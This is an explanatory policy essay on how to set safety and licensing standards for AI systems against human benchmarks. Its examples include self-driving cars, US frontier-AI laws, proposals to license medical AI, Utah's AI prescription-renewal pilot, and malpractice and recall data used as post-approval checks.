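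A driver who believes their risk is 60% below average will consider a car that is 50% safer than average less safe than their own driving. If most drivers feel this way, a regulator could satisfy them only by setting a much higher pass mark. But they can't almost all be right, and those who are wrong would be safer in the car. The RAND comparison of early and late introduction suggests how many lives might be lost by waiting a long time for near-perfect cars.

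Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, makes a similar complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says we have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Public opinion in Britain is less extreme. In workshops for the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Some of the demand for very safe cars may therefore come from misunderstanding the benchmark. Pedestrians have a stronger complaint than passengers, because they face the risk without choosing to ride in the car.

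### Assessing the makers

Regulators could also assess the people who build AI systems. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes licensing AI engineers much as states license doctors. Engineers would need an accredited education and would have to follow codes of practice. Professional tribunals could fine them or revoke their licences, and people they harmed could sue them for malpractice. An engineer whose employer demanded a rushed release could refuse, because agreeing would put their licence at risk.

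In a later law review article, Sharma gives the example of AI tools for COVID-19. Developers released hundreds within months, but reviewers found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested, and found none ready for use on patients. Competent engineers should have caught such errors, so the example supports requiring developers to have some training. It supports licensing less strongly, because many teams may have known better but been in a hurry.

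Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, doubts that AI developers should be held to a professional standard of care. Courts usually ask whether a defendant took reasonable care. With doctors and lawyers, they ask instead whether the defendant followed the profession's customary practice, and a jury may not find the custom itself unreasonable. A professional standard can therefore be more lenient than the ordinary one. Choi thinks an occupation deserves this treatment only if its work depends on judgments that experts can reasonably dispute, carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and provides something society can't do without.

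AI work clearly meets the condition about risk, but Choi questions whether it meets the other two. Deep learning may prove uniform enough for experts to agree on baseline standards, and courts could then apply ordinary reasonable care. Choi also considered AI services not yet essential, so discouraging some of them would do less harm than discouraging surgeons. For now, Choi prefers strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. The claim that AI services aren't essential already looks weaker than it did in 2024, because so many people now ask chatbots for medical advice when they can't get an appointment.

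Sharma replies that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession that will write them. Medicine developed this way, but it had thousands of independent practitioners who could criticise one another's methods. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and their practices could easily become the custom that protects them in court. Even a good licensing system would assess only the engineers, so the models would still need separate assessment, just as bridges are inspected even though bridge engineers need licences in most places.

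American states have started to regulate AI developers as companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

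None of the three laws requires a model to pass an exam, stay below a maximum error rate or be compared with human professionals. A developer could comply with all of them and release a model that got one prescription in ten wrong, though other laws might apply. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a company can make compliance easier by promising less. The audits will provide stronger evidence about how a developer behaves, but a well-run company can still make a model that is bad at a particular job.

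The planned UN regulation on automated driving would require a carmaker to have a safety management system and to monitor its cars in use, much as the state laws require frameworks and incident reports. Unlike those laws, it would also require the carmaker to show that the driving system itself is safe, with a structured argument and evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads.

### When product rules make sense

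Not every machine falls under the strictest product rules. Britain approves a mass-produced car as a type, by testing examples of the design and checking that the factory can keep building it correctly. Someone who builds a single car can have that car inspected instead. The more identical units a maker sells, the more sense it makes to examine the design thoroughly. The same reasoning supports testing one AI system for longer than one doctor.

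Product rules also make sense when a maker can change the design. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing made the aircraft compare two sensors instead of relying on one. Fatigue can't be designed out of pilots, so aviation law limits their working hours. A demanding standard can lead to a better product, but an equally demanding one for people would mostly exclude candidates.

Doctronic's prescribing system has both features. That supports assessing its design and demanding stronger evidence than a doctor has to provide, but it doesn't determine what the pass mark should be. Britain plans to approve self-driving cars as products but base the required level of safety on human drivers, and a medical regulator could likewise base its pass mark on doctors. Aviation's figure of one in a billion would be a poor substitute, because it came from aircraft accident records and a guess about how many ways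 an aircraft can fail.

Other AI systems fit product rules less well. A general chatbot has many identical copies and a maker who can change it, but it has no fixed job, so nobody can list its dangerous failures as engineers do for an aircraft. A regulator could more easily approve it for particular uses than for general use. Developers can't recall or repair copies of a model that anyone can download, so more of the checking has to happen before release. If hospitals used copies of a system that kept learning from their own patients, the copies would gradually become different systems. Approval of the original design would become less relevant each year, and each copy would need regular checks, as pilots do.

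## How medicine is setting standards for AI that treats patients

American regulators already treat much medical software as a product. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. For broader AI systems, the paper proposes licensing instead, somewhat as states license doctors. Other groups have since made rival proposals, and Utah is letting an AI system renew prescriptions under a temporary agreement.

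### Why device approval fits general models poorly

To get a device cleared, its maker has to tell the FDA what it is for. For example, a program that looks for dangerous lung lesions takes in a scan and gives a level of risk. The maker can run it on several hundred scans from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, then report how many cancers it caught and how many false alarms it raised. In most cases the maker only has to show that the program is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale.

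Nobody can test a general model so completely. One patient might ask it about a rash and the next about morphine for a dying parent. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient make more than a million combinations, and patients will describe those facts in their own words. In *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, Craven (2026) reports that Bakul Patel, a Google executive who used to lead digital health at the FDA, and David Blumenthal of Harvard conclude that no regulator could evaluate every possible interaction in advance. They add that an assessment before release could not capture everything the tool does afterwards.

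Device law also works best when a device has a single manufacturer. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that one company may build a model, another may adapt it for medicine and others may add plug-ins. If the finished system gives a dangerous answer, it may be unclear which company should have prevented it.

These problems matter much less when a general model has one narrow job. Doctronic's system decides whether to renew prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list, which is more like classifying a lesion than running a clinic. The FDA could test those decisions much as it tests other devices, even if a language model conducts the conversation. Licensing is more useful for a system that takes a full history from any patient who logs on.

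### Five proposals

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI systems through the same steps as clinicians. An AI system would first take "national board examinations" in defined skills, then work under supervision in designated health systems, as a resident does. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could switch the system off if it missed local targets. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could order repairs, put it on probation or revoke its licence. Penn LDI adds that the board would keep a public database of disciplined models.

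Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed this approach in JAMA, a leading medical journal, in April 2026, but set a specific pass mark. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system should achieve at least the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. A licence would last one or two years and cover defined work in one setting. In a rural clinic, for instance, the system might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

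The median candidate's score is well above the pass mark. On Step 2 of the USMLE, candidates need 218 to pass, while recent American graduates have averaged about 250. Half of all human candidates would fail to meet the standard that Bergman and colleagues set for AI, though nearly all of them go on to practise.

Current models could probably meet that demand easily, though it looks like the strictest in any of the five proposals. In the German study of licensing exams, even an open model easily beat the average student on text questions. A pass mark that nearly every good model exceeds will not separate safe systems from dangerous ones. A regulator would also need the exam's owners to supply the median, because candidates have received only a pass or a fail on the first step since 2022.

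Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the supervised period, but Bergman doesn't specify how many patients it should include or the maximum error rate. Supervisors' ratings of new hospital doctors did not predict how the doctors' patients fared, so reviewers should count specific errors and follow up patients instead of recording a general impression. Bergman also wants every health system to test the AI on its own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model.

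Patel and Blumenthal's proposal, published in March 2026, is the least detailed. They want generative AI to take traditional certification exams, work under expert clinicians, and go through retraining and recertification. They say that doctors' certification should not be a "literal blueprint", but that AI should meet the performance standards clinicians must meet before practising independently. The FDA or a new review board with public and private members could run the system. Craven quotes them describing it as an oversight mechanism and not a regulatory scheme, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

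The Cicero Institute's model bill would let a licensed company's AI diagnose and prescribe without a human checking each case. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system does at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This parity standard is based on the competence that malpractice law already expects of doctors. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, also has a draft of the bill to debate, called the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

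The American Medical Association would authorize AI systems to perform particular functions, not recognize them as a new kind of provider. A footnote in its October 2026 framework defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as opposed to a licence to practise medicine. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the framework's four questions about what an AI agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. In November, the AMA went further, clarifying in a new policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

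| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Cicero Institute | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | New exams for defined skills | Doctors' licensing exams | Doctors' certification exams | Benchmarks chosen by the state | Evidence for each function |
| Pass mark | Set for each skill | Median of recent candidates | Same standards as clinicians | Reasonably prudent human provider | No single figure |
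| Supervised trial | In designated health systems | Set number of patients | Similar to residency | Two provisional years; state may require doctors to review cases | – |
| Scope | Listed functions and patients | Listed functions in one setting | Clinical uses of generative AI | Approved services, up to fully autonomous care | Defined functions |
| Renewal | Yearly tests | Every one or two years | Periodic recertification | Annual performance reports | Continued proof of performance |
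| Liability | Clinician and institution for riskier work; developer as independence grows | Institution using the AI carries real responsibility | – | Company, with a cap on some damages while provisional | Each party for what it controls |
| Compared with doctors | Different tests, wider coverage over time | Higher pass mark, wider coverage over time | Equal pass mark | Equal pass mark, possibly weaker evidence at entry | Different permission, wider coverage over time |

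"Wider coverage over time" means more checking after approval than doctors face. For initial approval, most of these schemes would cover far less of medicine than a doctor's training does. This is reasonable if the licence is narrow, since a system that only reads eye scans doesn't need to know obstetrics.

### A licence by default

The Cicero Institute's bill has the clearest human benchmark, but a company might not have to meet it before treating patients. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed that deadline, the company could swear that it had met the minimum requirements and automatically receive a provisional licence. In version 2.0, published as *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), those requirements concern insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance, and the automatic licence lasts up to another 90 days while the state finishes its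 review.

The institute supports the deadline because shortages of doctors already harm patients, and an agency can prolong that harm by doing nothing. This is a fair argument for a time limit, but it doesn't justify treating silence as approval, because a late decision may mean only that the agency is short of staff. A state could instead refund the company's fee or send the application to an outside reviewer.

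Other parts of the August text would also make it harder for a state to insist on good evidence. The bill would let the state limit a provisional service to certain places or a maximum number of patients, but those limits would not apply to consenting patients whose doctor confirms that they have, for example, a terminal illness or several chronic conditions. Some of the sickest patients could use the service before the state had finished assessing it. These patients may have the most to gain if no human doctor is available, but a mistake could also hurt them most.

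The company would have to keep a record of every version of its algorithm for two years, so that investigators could replay a decision. The rule would exempt parts the company cannot access, such as another supplier's general-purpose language model, even though in many systems that model will be the part investigators most want to examine.

The bill also allows AI services unless the state identifies a specific risk supported by data. A new rule that materially restricted them would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block it. The institute says this would stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their incomes. The physician Azra Bihorac replies in Nonalgorithmic that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance mandates plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both sides, including the AMA, have money at stake, so a regulator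 should give more weight to evidence about patients than to either side's account of the other's motives.

The word "licence" matters less than the duties that come with it. A patient would be no safer with an authorised function than with a licensed provider if both had passed the same weak trial. But the word can mislead patients, who may assume that anything with a medical licence has been through something like medical school. The AMA's advice not to call AI a doctor is therefore reasonable.

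Bressman and Bergman both want national rules, because states are considering more than 250 bills on the subject. Bergman wants Congress to create a certification office within the health department, funded by developers' fees. States would have to accept the office's certification but would still control matters such as supervision and enforcement. A single office could fund better tests than 50 separate boards could, but its mistakes would affect the whole country. Congress is also considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI prescribe drugs without human approval.

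### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement on 6 January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* explains that the agreement covers patients with long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. These patients can chat with Doctronic's system online and request another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions, but its regulatory sandbox lets companies test new services under temporary exemptions.

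Utah hopes the AI system in its pilot program will reduce clinicians' workload, prevent gaps in treatment and give more patients access to care, according to Cabrera (2026) in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*. As a safeguard, doctors check the system's decisions, though less closely as the pilot goes on.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the agreement only after it had taken effect. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that overseeing refills was "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" (quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). In a response dated the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department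 of Commerce thanked the members for their expertise. It kept the programme running.

The board's complaint about consultation is justified. Its members decide who is qualified to practise medicine in Utah, and they might have improved the trial before any patient took part. The state could still have gone ahead against their advice.

CLEAR's *Utah pilot program for AI prescription refills* summarises their clinical objection, which is that a renewal requires judgment about the individual patient, such as whether the drug is working, causing side effects or interacting with other drugs. Some dangers are also hard to find by asking questions. Certain blood-pressure drugs can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level without obvious symptoms, and only a blood test will reveal it. A safe renewal system would need to check when the patient last had that test, and refuse the renewal if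 it was too long ago.

However, the system should be compared with how refills are handled now. American doctors often authorise a year's supply at once, and a busy practice may approve the next year's without speaking to the patient. A patient who has to answer the system's questions every 90 days could be checked more often than before. The board's objection would be more convincing with evidence of how often human reviewers catch a problem at renewal.

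Five months into the pilot, Medical Economics (2026) reported that initial results suggested the programme was working. But agreement with doctors doesn't measure what happened to the patients. Utah could measure this by offering the service to a random half of eligible patients and comparing missed doses and hospital admissions in the two groups. Suppose 2% of patients would normally go to hospital during the trial, and easier renewals cut this to 1.5%. The trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is many more than the 1,250 patients whose renewals doctors check individually, but it would be feasible for a service intended to operate across a whole state.

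In June the American College of Physicians urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The state was still refusing to halt the pilot in July, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. Utah has since announced outside evaluators, which should address one of the main criticisms of the early results, but the state still needs to say how good the results must be. Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with AI licences should set clear standards themselves rather than let developers choose the terms.

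### When the AI does better than doctors

Human performance is no longer a demanding target for AI on some tests of diagnosis, although the proposals that compare AI with human clinicians assume it is. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026, which compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to give a diagnosis.

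On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because a generalist would often refer such cases to a specialist. On more typical emergency cases, the gap was smaller but still large, at 80% to 47%. The physicians were allowed to use reference materials. In an earlier version of the study, released in 2025, physicians worked without them and got only about 20% of the hard cases right.

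If these figures applied to real emergency patients, the AI would diagnose 330 more of every 1,000 correctly. It would meet any sensible parity standard for diagnosis by a wide margin, and a regulator who set a higher standard would have to explain how it would benefit patients.

But real patients, unlike simulated ones, may not answer the question they are asked, because they are confused, embarrassed or unconscious. The system could lose about two-fifths of its accuracy in real use before it fell to the physicians' 47%, assuming they lost none of theirs. That is a wide margin, but older chatbots lost more in the British trial, where their accuracy at naming a relevant condition fell by nearly two-thirds when members of the public used them. An emergency department would also want to know how the system handles people with nothing seriously wrong, since unnecessary tests can cause harm too.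 The Microsoft result is a strong reason to begin supervised trials in hospitals, but it does little to justify using the system without them.

Khosla, Emanuel and their co-authors argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may surpass physicians who use AI. This challenges the compromise many people would prefer, in which the AI advises and a doctor decides. Some earlier experiments are consistent with their argument. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The doctors seem to have gained little from GPT-4's advice, even though it was better than their own judgment.

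The same group's later experiment on treatment decisions was less discouraging. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

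As an AI system improves, human review can become harmful even if the reviewing doctor is just as skilled as before. Suppose the AI gets 80 of 100 cases right and the doctor corrects a third of its 20 mistakes. This helps about seven patients, but the review does more harm than good if the doctor wrongly overrules more than about 8% of the AI's correct answers. If the AI gets 98 cases right and the doctor still corrects a third of its mistakes, the review helps less than one patient per 100. The doctor would then have to overrule fewer than about one in 150 correct answers for the review to do more good than harm.

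The AMA disagrees with the conclusion that doctors should step back. It says its members adopted a policy in June that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Critics of autonomous AI have good replies to the arithmetic. It counts every mistake equally, but catching one fatal overdose may justify many needless second opinions. Doctors could also learn when to trust the system, which the volunteers in a short experiment had little chance to do. And most of the evidence comes from written cases, where doctors lose the main advantage of being in the room, which is that they can notice things like a patient's shortness of breath.

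These replies support keeping doctors involved only where they demonstrably catch serious errors. Chevon Rariy, a physician who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that it is unrealistic to ask overworked clinicians to audit every output. Bergman argues that helping existing doctors work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands, so only AI that works with little or no supervision would expand capacity. For each task, a regulator could randomly assign cases to the AI alone or to the AI with a doctor, compare the serious errors, and require human approval only where it reduces them.

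### What protects patients after approval

Doctors remain under a kind of supervision throughout their careers, through medical boards and malpractice law. The evidence suggests that these protections are fairly weak. If they worked very well, they could justify a more lenient entry test for doctors than for an AI system without them.

State boards seem to miss serious cases. They discipline only about three or four in every 1,000 licensed doctors a year, though that could be because nearly all doctors are good. Public Citizen found in 2011 that hospitals had restricted or removed the clinical privileges of 10,672 doctors over about two decades, and that 55% of them had faced no action from a state board. Some may have deserved none, since a hospital can act for reasons that don't make a doctor unfit to practise elsewhere. Still, a board that overlooks so many warnings from hospitals can't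 be relied on to find dangerous doctors quickly.

Malpractice claims are concentrated among a few doctors. David Studdert and colleagues (2016) studied 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 American doctors over ten years. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the claims. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one.

Boards cannot prevent a third of malpractice by removing that 1%, because they cannot identify these doctors until some of the harm has happened. About 8,700 doctors had two or more paid claims. Revoking their licences after the second claim would have prevented only about 3,700 later claims, or less than 6% of the total. Removing every doctor after a single claim would have prevented at most 19%, but it would have removed about 54,000 doctors, many of them competent surgeons and obstetricians in specialties where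 claims are common.

Most negligence also never leads to a claim. In a large study of New York hospitals in the 1980s, A. Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed one. Claims therefore reveal very little about any single doctor. At the rate in Studdert's data, an average doctor would have a paid claim about once in 135 years, and a doctor twice as dangerous would have one about every 70 years.

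An AI system that did the work of 1,000 average doctors would attract about seven paid malpractice claims a year if its claim rate matched theirs, and about 15 if it was twice as dangerous. A regulator could notice that difference within a year or two. Regulators could therefore learn more from malpractice claims about a widely used AI system than about a single doctor, provided that patients know an AI treated them and the claims go into one register. The public database that Bressman and colleagues propose would be more useful if it included these claims as well as disciplinary decisions.

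Regular sampling can find problems sooner, but small random samples are not enough to catch rare flaws reliably. Suppose a system handles 2,000 renewals a month and doctors check 5% of them. A flaw that affects one renewal in 1,000 would appear in the sample in only about one month in ten. Doctors would find more flaws by concentrating their checks on high-risk drugs, patients who later go to hospital, and the first weeks after an update. They would still need some random checks, because nobody can predict where every flaw will be.

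Device law also gives regulators the power of recall. Branda Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all, and that about 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls probably reflect both working monitoring and weak testing before release. Many of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial.

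Switching off a system that treats patients is also riskier than withdrawing a tool that only advises doctors, because patients who rely on the system for their prescriptions could run out of medicine. The Cicero Institute's bill deals with this risk better than most proposals by requiring each company to plan for closure and be ready to transfer its patients' records within 72 hours. A regulator should also check that enough human clinicians are available to take over.

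The bill is less convincing on compensation. It suggests malpractice cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, which is normal for one doctor. If a flaw injured 1,000 patients, $3 million would be only $3,000 each. But the bill also calls for cover to take the number of patients into account, so a state could and should demand much more.

Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising clinician and institution liable for higher-risk work, and shift liability to the developer as the system becomes more independent. Shifting liability to the developer is sensible, because a developer can repair a fault that no individual doctor would see. But holding clinicians liable could be unfair if they have to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day and cannot realistically check them. The AMA's liability brief would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information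 and ability to prevent harm. Under that rule, a hospital that gave a doctor ten seconds per case would be responsible for the mistakes the doctor had no time to catch.
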